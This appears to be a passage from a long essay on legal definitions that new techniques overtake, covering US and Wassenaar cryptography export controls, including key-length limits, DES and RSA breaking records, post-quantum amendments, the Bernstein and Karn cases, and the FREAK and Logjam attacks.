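Only Parliament can move the limit, because the update power lets ministers expand the definition of an embryo but not change the number of days. Moving the limit would affect embryo models too, even though it does not apply to them. To check whether a model of the third or fourth week is accurate, scientists must compare it with a real embryo of the same age, which British law does not let them grow.

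## Cryptography defined by key length

The 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to check because it is a number. In the 1990s, American officials also used a number, key length, to decide which encryption products companies could sell abroad. Companies could export a product with a 40-bit key fairly easily, but usually could not export one with a longer key.

During the Cold War the United States treated encryption as a weapon, and the State Department kept it on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department ran a milder list for "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), written by an expert committee on cryptography policy, State Department officials could take as long as they liked to decide on a licence for an item on the Munitions List, and no court could review a refusal, while the Commerce Department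 reviewed a product only once. Software companies therefore badly wanted their products moved to the Commerce Department's list.

### Forty bits

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, reached an agreement with the government on mass-market software. A program would move to the Commerce list if it encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two commercial ciphers, and used a 40-bit key. Programs often encrypt such a key with a public key to send it to the other party, and the agreement limited that public key to 512 bits. The program also had to prevent users from changing either limit.

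The State Department had a simple test for whether a product qualified. It sent the company some data and a key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and the product passed if the result matched the known answer.

The National Research Council's committee was "unable to find a specific analytical basis" for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on export licences, would release only what it could break. The committee pointed out that people who reason this way must reject any limit the NSA accepts, which makes agreement impossible.

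Still, the outsiders' suspicion of 40 bits was reasonable. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA decrypted a 40-bit message containing a made-up order from Netscape's online shop by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer.

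### The case for the limits and the case against

Senior intelligence officials accepted that their agencies' ability to read foreign communications would eventually decline, but they wanted to delay this. Licensing also let the government learn in detail what companies were building and influence it. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant fraction of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted.

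This argument was stronger than the industry admitted. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software, so holding back American products affected what most people used. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, though it could not separate their effect from a lack of interest in security.

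The industry replied that determined foreigners could get encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Major powers used their own ciphers, which American export law could not restrict. Companies also complained that they could not predict the government's decisions. One had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had told it that approval would be a formality.

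Export law weakened encryption inside the United States, even though it did not restrict its use there. About half of American companies' sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold everyone the weaker one. Netscape offered a stronger browser in shops, but most Americans downloaded the export version because it was more convenient. The FBI acknowledged to the committee that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home. This arguably helped the police, but Congress had never voted to restrict what encryption Americans could use.

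### From 40 bits to 56

In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would transfer control of all commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. According to *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop a "key recovery" system, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key, within two years. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

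The policy offered something to both the industry, which had pressed for looser controls, and law enforcement, which wanted access to keys. The administration justified the policy by saying that worldwide public-key encryption needed an infrastructure in which third parties would hold spare keys. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who would hold the keys and who could use them. The transfer was also less generous than it looked, because the administration did not apply to encryption the usual Commerce provision that considers whether foreign buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy.

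Most 56-bit products used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977. Officials maintained that breaking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine to prove them wrong. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours and decrypting a message that read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

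Two months later the administration dropped its demand for key recovery and allowed 56-bit products to be exported to every country except seven that it listed as state sponsors of terrorism. The White House said the change would help American companies while still protecting police and intelligence interests. EFF had hoped that an honest debate would reverse the policy of weak encryption, but the cipher the government released for general use was the one EFF had just broken.

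Only certain buyers could get stronger products. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* lists foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers, health organisations and online merchants, each with its own definition and conditions. Hospitals could qualify, but pharmaceutical companies could not. The policy also allowed public keys of up to 1,024 bits alongside a 56-bit cipher.

### The Wassenaar limits and the rules of January 2000

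American companies also complained that their foreign competitors faced weaker rules. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty states (33 at the time) keep a common list of controlled dual-use goods. Until 1998, the list's general exemption for software let members freely export mass-market encryption programs. The American government pressed its partners to close this gap, arguing that this would put American companies on an equal footing.

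In December 1998 the members agreed to control symmetric encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market goods. For common public-key methods, including those based on factoring, the limit was 512 bits. The change removed controls on the weakest products and, for the first time, imposed them on strong mass-market software.

In September 1999 the United States went much further. The administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review, except in the seven listed countries. They could also export retail products to government buyers. Companies would have to report exports to foreign buyers of products with keys longer than 64 bits. The administration again spoke of balancing commerce and privacy against security, and it proposed a bill on how the government could use and disclose keys obtained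 under court orders.

Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised the draft rules, and the Commerce Department broadened them before issuing them on 14 January 2000. Pressure had also come from Congress, where three House committees had approved versions of a bill to loosen the controls, although the armed services and intelligence committees had approved much more restrictive versions. In October 2000 the government relaxed the rules again for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

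In about eight years the basic limit had gone from 40 bits to 56, and then a review had largely replaced it.

### How long a key lasts

To break a symmetric cipher by brute force, an attacker tries every key until one works. The time needed for all of them is the number of keys divided by the number tried per second. EFF gave its machine's speed as more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus' *des key search*, a page about the machine, gives more than 92 billion. At a round 90 billion, a 56-bit key takes

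2⁵⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds,

or a little over nine days. On average the right key turns up halfway through. EFF was lucky: Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, records that it had searched only 24.8% of the keys.

The table gives the same calculation for the other key lengths. Its last column shows the trend if an attacker's speed has doubled every 18 months since 1998, which is an assumption rather than a measurement.

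| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them in 1998 | Same budget in 2026, on that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days | 2 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years | 8 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ years |

In 1998, a 64-bit key would have kept out an attacker with one EFF machine, but not an attacker with a few hundred. Whether 64 bits is strong therefore depends on the date and the attacker's budget, and the number in the regulation doesn't account for either.

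Search time also depends on hardware. The MIT student's graphics computer tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. EFF's machine cost about three times as much and could try every 56-bit key, 65,536 times as many, in less time. The comparison somewhat favors EFF's machine, because its chips could attack only DES, while the student attacked RC4 with a general-purpose computer. But a government can also order custom chips. In January 1999, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 computers on the internet together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

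Raising the limit on a schedule would have been little use. If attackers gain one bit every 18 months, as the table assumes, a 56-bit limit from 1998 would have risen to about 75 bits by 2026. But a longer key adds almost no burden for the user, so software companies had no reason to move up one bit at a time, and they went from 40 or 56 bits to 128. The scheduled limit would not have reached 128 bits until about 2106.

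An inspector can also learn little from key length about how carefully somebody built a product. The National Research Council's committee looked at manuals for foreign products and found that a Danish product used 56-bit DES but made the key from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸ possible keys, about 209 billion, fewer than a 38-bit key allows. EFF's machine could have tried them all in under three seconds. A rule that released 40-bit products and controlled 56-bit ones would have classed this product as strong.

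### Factoring 512 bits and 896 bits

The 512-bit limit for public keys became outdated in a different way. RSA, the best-known public-key method, relies on factoring large numbers being hard, and attackers get better at factoring through improved mathematics and software as well as faster machines.

Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The usual conversion formula gives about 57 bits for a 512-bit RSA key, so the Wassenaar limits of 56 bits for symmetric keys and 512 bits for RSA were closely matched. The 1,024-bit keys that the United States allowed in 1998 are equivalent to about 80 bits, far more than the 56-bit cipher allowed with them.

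Because the two limits were well matched, they failed at about the same time. Between January and August 1999 an international team factored RSA-155, a 512-bit challenge number, so the limit was less than a year old when researchers publicly broke a key of that size. In 2009 a hobbyist factored a calculator maker's 512-bit key on one home computer in 73 days. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes taking 32 hours on a desktop to factor a 512-bit key that came with a Netscape browser in March 1999 and was used to certify the identity of websites. The export rules were lenient towards products that only checked identity, so they probably weren't the reason that key was so short, but his result shows how little protection a 512-bit key now gives.

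The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with Devin, the company's AI coding agent. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, then published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number. He had found them on 19 September with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

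Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 processors running at once. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical break. It extrapolates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number.

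Keys of 1,024 bits are more vulnerable. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers reduced the computation needed to factor them and to forge signatures. Browsers stopped trusting keys of that size over a decade ago.

The Wassenaar list still controls RSA with keys longer than 512 bits. An 896-bit key is well above that limit, although one researcher has shown that he can break it with an AI model and some idle processors.

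### When ordinary products crossed the line

The key-length limits came to cover too much, whereas the wording of the 1990 Act left out embryos that Parliament would have wanted to regulate. As computers got faster, products below the limit stopped being secure enough to be useful, so buyers moved to products above it. By early 1996 the version of Netscape's browser sold in American shops used 128-bit keys by default with American servers. In October 2000 the US government chose a cipher with keys of 128 to 256 bits to replace DES as its standard. By then a 56-bit limit covered nearly every serious security product, including those that protected shopping and email.

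Whether this made the limit over-inclusive depends on its purpose. If the only purpose was to preserve intelligence agencies' ability to read foreign communications, the limit still covered the right products, because a 128-bit message is no easier to read when millions of people use the same product. The complaint was then that complying had become too expensive. But the government also said it wanted to protect commerce and privacy, and for those purposes a rule that treated an ordinary web browser as a sensitive export covered too much.

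Governments mostly kept the key-length limit and added exceptions, as they had from the start. Even in the 40-bit period, banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, partly because officials accepted that the world's financial system needed it. Each later exception depended on who the buyer was or how the product was sold, neither of which can be inferred from key length.

The most important exception in the Wassenaar list is the Cryptography Note, also known as the mass-market note. It exempts products from control if the public can buy them without restriction through ordinary retail channels, and if users can install them without much help from the supplier and cannot easily change their encryption. The December 1998 version still limited keys to 64 bits. The members removed that limit two years later, and the United States did the same for its own mass-market products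 in 2002. After that, whether a product was controlled depended more on how it was sold than on how hard its encryption was to break.

The note is a sensible fix, because a government has little hope of keeping a product from foreign buyers when any shop or website will sell it. But it abandons much of the original purpose, because it exempts encryption for being widely used, and the most widely used encryption is the kind that most affects an intelligence agency.

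Under the American rules, licence exception ENC lets companies export encryption products that are still controlled without an individual licence, if they meet conditions that depend on the product, the buyer and the destination. For many products, the company can now classify the item itself and send the government a yearly report. For more sensitive ones, such as some high-capacity network equipment, it must first submit technical details and wait for a review. The agencies can therefore still find out what companies are selling, which was one of their original aims.

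Suppose a company writes a messaging app with 128-bit keys. The basic definition covers the app because its keys are longer than 56 bits. If the company sells it to the public through an app store and users cannot replace the cipher, the mass-market note takes it out of the main control. If the company builds a custom version for a foreign bank, the note no longer applies and the company has to check whether ENC does, even though the two versions may contain the same encryption. Neither version is likely to need an individual licence, but the company has to work through the rules to find that out, which is easier for a large company with export lawyers than for a two-person startup.

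This structure is untidy, but it let trade continue without governments having to agree on a new definition of strong encryption. Governments could also still apply controls to unusual products and hostile destinations.

### Export modes after the export limits

The old limits also remained in software. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two programs use a protocol called TLS, originally SSL, to exchange lists of the ciphers they support and settle on one. In the 1990s the protocol's designers included "export" modes, with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit key exchange, so that products sold abroad could meet American rules. The rules of January 2000 removed most of the need for these modes, but many servers continued to support them.

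In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK, which worked in four steps:

1. An attacker on the network between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message into a request for the export mode of RSA.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit public key, signed with its normal, longer key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key, although it never asked for one.
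4. The attacker factors the short key, works out the secrets that protect the connection and can then read or alter what passes over it.

The factoring took about seven hours and cost around $100 on rented computers. An attacker could reuse the result for different visitors, because many servers kept using the same short key until somebody restarted them. The bug affected Apple's Safari, the browser on many Android phones and, as Microsoft soon confirmed, Windows. More than a third of the websites that browsers trusted for secure connections still accepted the export mode.

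That May, another group of researchers announced Logjam, an attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret by exchanging numbers in public. The method is safe only if a calculation involving a large prime is too hard to reverse. An attacker could again ask the server for the export mode, which used a 512-bit prime. This time the attack did not require a browser bug, because the protocol did not have the server sign its choice of mode, and browsers accepted short primes.

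Logjam also exploited the fact that many servers shared the same few primes. After spending about a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by making their browsers reject primes that short.

The maintainers of browsers and servers share the blame for these attacks, because export law had not required the weak modes for fifteen years and they could have removed them. But old options tend to stay in software because removing one may break a connection that someone still needs. The National Research Council's committee had warned in 1996 that an attacker would look for the weakest point in a network, and that the export rules would create weak points abroad. By 2015, phones and servers in the United States had them too, although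 the limits had never legally applied there.

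## Cryptography defined by method and by function

An exporter of encryption software has to know more than the length of its keys. Export controls also depend on what the encryption does, on the mathematics behind it and on what the product is for. The American and European versions of the Wassenaar list put these conditions in an entry numbered 5A002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, gives the text. The main paragraph covers a product that meets five conditions:

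1. It uses "cryptography for data confidentiality", meaning cryptography that does anything beyond a list of exempt functions, such as authentication and digital signatures.
2. It has a "described security algorithm", meaning a cipher of a listed type and, for the older types, above a listed size.
3. The buyer can use the encryption as supplied, or can switch it on without needing some secure form of activation.
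4. The product is mainly for information security, communication, networking, computing or storing information, or it contains a component that the entry would cover if sold alone.
5. No exclusion applies, such as the mass-market note.

The definition therefore combines function, method, quantity and capacity, and a new technique can get past any of them.

### Public-key methods listed by their mathematics

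For symmetric ciphers, the second condition requires only a key longer than 56 bits, however the cipher works. For public-key methods, it depends on the mathematical problem an attacker would have to solve. The listed problems are factoring, which protects RSA, and the discrete logarithm, which protects Diffie–Hellman key exchange. For example, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 17, 3⁴ is 81, which leaves 13. It is easy to get 13 from the exponent 4, but recovering 4 from 13 means finding a discrete logarithm, which nobody can do on an ordinary computer when 17 is replaced by a prime hundreds of digits long.

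A definition of this kind covers ciphers that its drafters had never heard of. The entry already applies to any new method whose security depends on factoring large numbers. But a method based on another problem falls outside the public-key list, however strong it is.

Wassenaar members wrote the list in 1998, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security the algorithms it addressed stayed the same for the next twenty years. The drafters had alternatives to consider. Robert McEliece had published a public-key method based on error-correcting codes in 1978, but its keys were so large that hardly anybody used it, so leaving it out barely weakened the controls at the time. The gap in the 1990 Act differs in this respect, because the official reports its drafters had did not describe CNR.

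The omission became important because of quantum computing. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer, if anyone could build one, would solve both listed problems quickly. Cryptographers responded by developing "post-quantum" methods, which run on ordinary computers but depend on problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. By 2019 some commercial products used these methods, and the bureau acknowledged that no Wassenaar control covered them, although the public-key list still covered the older methods they were designed to replace.

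The members agreed an amendment in December 2018, and the United States adopted it on 23 May 2019. It added three problems.

| Problem, in the entry's words | What an attacker has to do | Named examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortest vector or closest vector problems associated with lattices" | In a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions, find the shortest step between two points, or the grid point nearest to a given position | NewHope, Frodo, NTRUEncrypt, Kyber, Titanium |
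| "Finding isogenies between Supersingular elliptic curves" | Find a hidden map of a certain kind from one curve to another | Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation (SIKE) |
| "Decoding random codes" | Remove deliberate errors from a message written in a code with no visible structure | McEliece, Niederreiter |

A separate paragraph of the entry covers "quantum cryptography", which is a different technique despite the similar name. It distributes keys by sending particles of light and needs special equipment.

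The amendment probably changed less than it seems to. Most products use a public-key method only to pass on a symmetric key, so a product that used a lattice method to pass a 128-bit key already met the second condition because of its symmetric cipher. The earlier definition did leave out products that used the new methods but had no symmetric cipher of their own, such as a chip that only exchanges keys. The bureau justified the change on grounds of consistent treatment and a level playing field. Companies could use licence exception ENC for the new methods as they did for the old ones.

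The old wording set the threshold at "in excess of 56 bits of symmetric key length, or equivalent". Although "or equivalent" seems to cover any sufficiently strong method, it did not close the gap, because a technical note defined the whole phrase by reference to symmetric key length, factoring and discrete logarithms. The amendment replaced the phrase with "described security algorithm" because experts had not settled how to compare the strength of post-quantum and older methods.

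The three new classes have no minimum size, perhaps because setting one would have required the comparison that the experts could not make. The definition of "described security algorithm" therefore covers a lattice cipher small enough for a student to break by hand, but not 512-bit RSA. This is over-inclusive, but few companies sell ciphers that weak.

### What naming examples gains and costs

In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack on SIKE that recovered a key at the scheme's lowest proposed security level in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers soon accepted that it was insecure. The 2019 wording therefore includes an insecure method among its examples of cryptography that governments should control.

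The attack exploited extra information that SIKE publishes about its curves. Finding an isogeny without that information is still hard, so the class still contains other methods. The definition gives SIKE as its example in brackets, which makes it very hard to argue that SIKE has dropped out of the class, even though a scheme with no security arguably cannot have security "based on" anything.

Naming examples is useful mainly because it prevents such arguments. Cryptographers usually describe Kyber's security in terms of a problem called module learning with errors, which they relate to lattice problems by a mathematical proof. An engineer who read only the entry's general wording might reasonably wonder whether it covered Kyber. Naming Kyber in the entry removes that doubt.

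The names in the 2019 text have gone out of date. NewHope and Titanium never became standards, and Kyber became one in 2024 under a new name, ML-KEM, which the text does not contain. The entry still covers ML-KEM because its general description applies and the names are only examples, introduced with "e.g." If the drafters had listed only the names, the renaming would have raised doubt about whether ML-KEM was covered, and a small variation on any of the schemes would have fallen outside the entry. Leaving a broken scheme among the examples does little harm by comparison, because companies have strong reason to stop using it.

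The public-key list still covers only the problems it names. It does not include solving large systems of quadratic equations in many variables, which cryptographers have also used as a basis for public-key methods. Someone would have to notice that such a method was in commercial use and then get the members to amend the list again.

### Hiding a message without encrypting it

In March 1998 Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and co-inventor of RSA, described a technique in *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest 1998) that did not use encryption in the usual sense. The sender first authenticates the message by breaking it into numbered packets and attaching to each a message authentication code, a tag computed from the packet's contents and a secret key. The receiver has the same key and can recompute each tag to check it. At this stage anyone can still read the packets.

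The sender, or somebody else, then mixes in fake packets with random tags, which Rivest called chaff. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the bits 101, one per packet. Each real packet travels with a fake one that has the same number and the opposite bit. The tags below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Packet number | Bit | Tag | Result of Bob's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3127 | Wrong, discard |
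| 1 | 1 | 8846 | Right, keep |
| 2 | 0 | 5093 | Right, keep |
| 2 | 1 | 7310 | Wrong, discard |
| 3 | 0 | 1958 | Wrong, discard |
| 3 | 1 | 6624 | Right, keep |

Bob is left with 1, 0, 1. An eavesdropper sees the first three columns but cannot check the tags, so each of the eight possible three-bit messages looks equally likely to her. With 64-bit tags, the chance that a random tag is correct is one in 2⁶⁴.

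The basic method is wasteful. At Rivest's estimate of about 100 bits per packet, a 140-character text message would grow to roughly 28 kilobytes. He also gave a more efficient version, which first scrambles the whole message in a way that anyone can undo, but only if they have every piece. Alice can then send the scrambled message in 1,024-bit blocks, and a long message needs relatively few fake blocks.

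According to Rivest, the American authorities automatically approved software for export if it only authenticated messages, because they did not consider this encryption. If encryption is defined by method, his technique of chaffing and winnowing therefore falls outside the export restrictions, because computing a tag is authentication, making up a random tag requires no key, and the message bits are sent unencrypted. Young (1998), in *Rivest's Chaffing and Winnowing*, circulated a New York Times report that the technique could get around the export policy.

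A test of function gives a different answer, because a product that does both steps keeps messages secret. Rivest admitted that his technique "qualifies as encryption" under a definition broad enough to include every way of achieving confidentiality. He thought such a definition would miss what was new about the technique, but a government that wants to read foreign messages cares more about whether it can read them than about how the sender hid them.

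Such a product would probably meet the first of the current entry's two conditions. The bureau's guidance *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality* defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, which includes verifying the origin or content of a message. A program that adds chaff to hide the content does more than that. But the product may not meet the second condition, and the entry covers only products that meet both. American regulations define a symmetric algorithm as one that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and an authentication tag does neither. An exporter could therefore argue that the product has no "described security algorithm", whatever the length of its key, though officials would no doubt resist this.

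Rivest's most interesting case is also hard to classify by function. Alice and Bob use ordinary authentication software, and Charles, who runs their internet provider, adds the chaff. Alice's software does not hide anything, and Charles has no key. The three may not have agreed to this, and Alice and Bob may not even want secrecy. Export law applies to items, and no single item here provides confidentiality. A regulator could treat the whole arrangement as one system, but would then have to decide who had exported it.

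The case also undermined the policy of key recovery, which the government was still promoting in early 1998. Charles has no key to hand over, and Alice and Bob have only an authentication key. Anyone who held that key could forge their messages as well as read them, and Rivest noted that the government had long said it did not want access to such keys.

He concluded that attempts to regulate confidentiality by regulating encryption "must fail", which is too strong. The controls had still slowed the spread of encryption in ordinary software, and the technique did not change that because almost nobody built it into a product. His example better supports the narrower claim that an exemption for one use of cryptography can give exporters the components for another.

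### The same code in a book and on a disk

Another dispute concerned the form in which people exported encryption methods. In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several ciphers. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which a computer then translates into instructions it can run. The department replied within three weeks that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classed the disk as a "defense article".

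The Munitions List covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so the government could defend the distinction by what each object could do. In its *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the State Department stressed that Karn's code was only a few steps away from a working encryption program. That was true, but a reader could get the same code by typing it in or scanning it from the book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP this way, from printed books that had left the United States legally.

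In March 1996, the federal district court in Washington ruled against Karn. It held in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) that the export statute barred judges from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. Karn could still challenge the rule under the Constitution, but the court rejected his free speech claim because the rule did not target the content of the code. It also rejected his claim that treating the disk differently from the book was unconstitutionally arbitrary. The judge called the matter a "political question". In the cloning litigation, by contrast, three levels of court examined what the definition meant.

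The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list while Karn was appealing, and the appeals court sent his case back to the lower court. The new rules explicitly exempted printed source code but not the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. The government also reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan, so whether a book was exempt might depend on its typeface.

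Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code and later in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. He sued in California, where Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* quotes her view that the exception for print "makes little or no sense and is untenable".

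In May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court upheld her decision by two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a "prior restraint", which American courts allow only with strict safeguards. The rules had few such safeguards: officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications that went to the President had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

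The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without informing anybody. The judges answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that speech would still be protected when they did. This is a good reply to the claim that any functional element removes protection. But the government still faces the difficulty that publishing the text of a cipher can be the same act as supplying the cipher.

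The victory stopped being a precedent on 30 September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Venable (1998), the law firm representing Karn, told the court in Washington that an Ohio judge had ruled against Junger on 2 July 1998, expressly disagreeing with Judge Patel. In April 2000 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new regulations.

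Under those regulations, issued in January 2000, people could publish encryption source code on the internet without review if they notified the government. Since March 2021 they have had to notify it only about non-standard cryptography. The government gave up most of its control over published code without changing the definition of encryption and without a final court ruling that it had to give up that control. Bernstein continued his case against the remaining rules until 2003, when the judge dismissed it because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

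### Fridges, vending machines and chat apps

By the 2000s so many ordinary products contained encryption that a definition based on the cipher alone covered fire alarms and household appliances. The United States responded in 2008 by exempting "ancillary cryptography" from technical review and reporting. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members agreed to remove such products from the encryption controls altogether. The bureau's summary, *June 2010 Amendments to the Encryption Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (2010), describes how the United States adopted the change.

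The bureau's *Identifying Encryption Items* gives the wording of the new rule, Note 4. The rule excluded a product from the encryption controls if its primary function was not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information, and if the encryption only supported the primary function. The exporter also had to give officials the details on request. Communication in support of entertainment, mass broadcasting, copyright protection or medical records did not disqualify a product. Note 4 therefore excluded games consoles, hospital scheduling software, and fridges that encrypt their fault reports.

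The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the primary function as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item", and as the function that is not there to support other functions. Its later guidance, *5A002 a.1-a.5*, applies this to several pairs of similar products:

| Covered by the main paragraph | Outside it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose laptop | A child's laptop that connects only to one site for learning to read |
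| A Wi-Fi chip for a mobile phone | A chip that lets a utility meter talk only to its own meter readers |
| A chat app for text, images and video | An app that lets a customer and a garage talk securely about a car repair |

The laptop and chip examples are fairly convincing because the excluded version can do less. A buyer could not easily use a meter chip to hold a secret conversation. The repair app is more doubtful. If it lets the customer type freely and attach photographs, two people could use it to talk privately about anything. Its encryption might be identical to the chat app's. The bureau classes the app by what its makers designed it for, but an intelligence agency would be more interested in what messages it can carry.

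One of the newer exclusions listed in the bureau's *Decontrol* comes closer to that concern. It covers some network devices for civil industry if their security functions protect only "non-arbitrary data", meaning readings such as temperature or pressure that the user cannot change. A device limited in this way is of little use for sending secret messages. A limit on what a device can do is harder to evade than a stated purpose, and an inspector can check it by trying to send other data.

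In December 2016 the Wassenaar members rewrote Note 4. The entry had covered everything with encryption and then excluded products with other purposes, but it now lists the purposes it covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that the scope did not change. Export Law Blog's *BIS Implements Wassenaar's Note 4 Amendment* (2017) complained that the new version would be harder to explain to clients, and mocked its official example of a car with a built-in mobile phone.

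That example concerns products with a secondary function. The car's main purpose is driving, but the phone inside it encrypts calls, so whether the entry covers the car depends on whether it would cover the phone if sold separately. A mass-market phone is exempt, so the car is too. The blog's example of a product that the entry would cover was the shoe phone of the television spy Maxwell Smart. A shoe's main purpose is walking, but the blog assumed that the telephone in this one used non-standard encryption and would not be exempt. Without this rule, a company could avoid the controls on a device by building it into something harmless.

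### How the list changes

Each of these repairs went through the same process. A member state proposes a change, experts from the member states examine it, and the annual meeting, usually in December, adopts it if no member objects. The list has no legal force of its own, so each state must then write the change into its own law. The United States does this by regulation and does not have to consult the public first.

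The table shows how long the American step took for six sets of changes. The later dates come from the rules already described, the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, and the bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021).

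| Members agreed | Change | United States adopted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Primary-function note | June 2010 | 6 months |
| December 2015 | That year's changes | September 2016 | 9 months |
| December 2016 | Rewriting of the note, with other changes | August 2017 | 8 months |
| December 2018 | Post-quantum methods and four other technologies | May 2019 | 5 months |
| December 2018 | The rest of that year's changes | September 2020 | 21 months |
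| December 2019 | That year's changes | March 2021 | 15 months |

Officials can evidently move quickly when they choose to, since they adopted five technologies from the 2018 package sixteen months before the rest. Even 21 months is short compared with the eight years Parliament took to replace the definition of an embryo. But the table measures time only from when the members agreed, and most of the delay with post-quantum methods came before that. The members met every year for two decades without adding to the list of mathematical problems. Governments can fix a definition at a yearly meeting only if someone puts the problem on the agenda.

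The process also requires consensus, and Russia is a member. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, agreeing on new controls became much harder, and other members began adopting controls without the whole group's agreement. Britain did so in April 2024 and the United States in September 2024. Both controlled quantum computers with 34 or more working qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits), but included the smaller of these only if their error rates were very low. The American rule lets companies export the new items without a licence to countries that have adopted matching controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and some chip-making equipment to the EU's list, although Wassenaar's members had not agreed to control them.

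These measures apply to machines that might one day break RSA, not to encryption itself. States could fill a new gap in the list of mathematical problems the same way, by agreeing on wording and adopting it separately. This would be faster than waiting for a deadlocked Wassenaar meeting to agree, but companies would have to check each country's list, and those whose governments acted first would face rivals under weaker rules. American companies complained of this disadvantage in encryption before 1998, and the common list was supposed to address it.

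## AI definitions that new techniques have already overtaken

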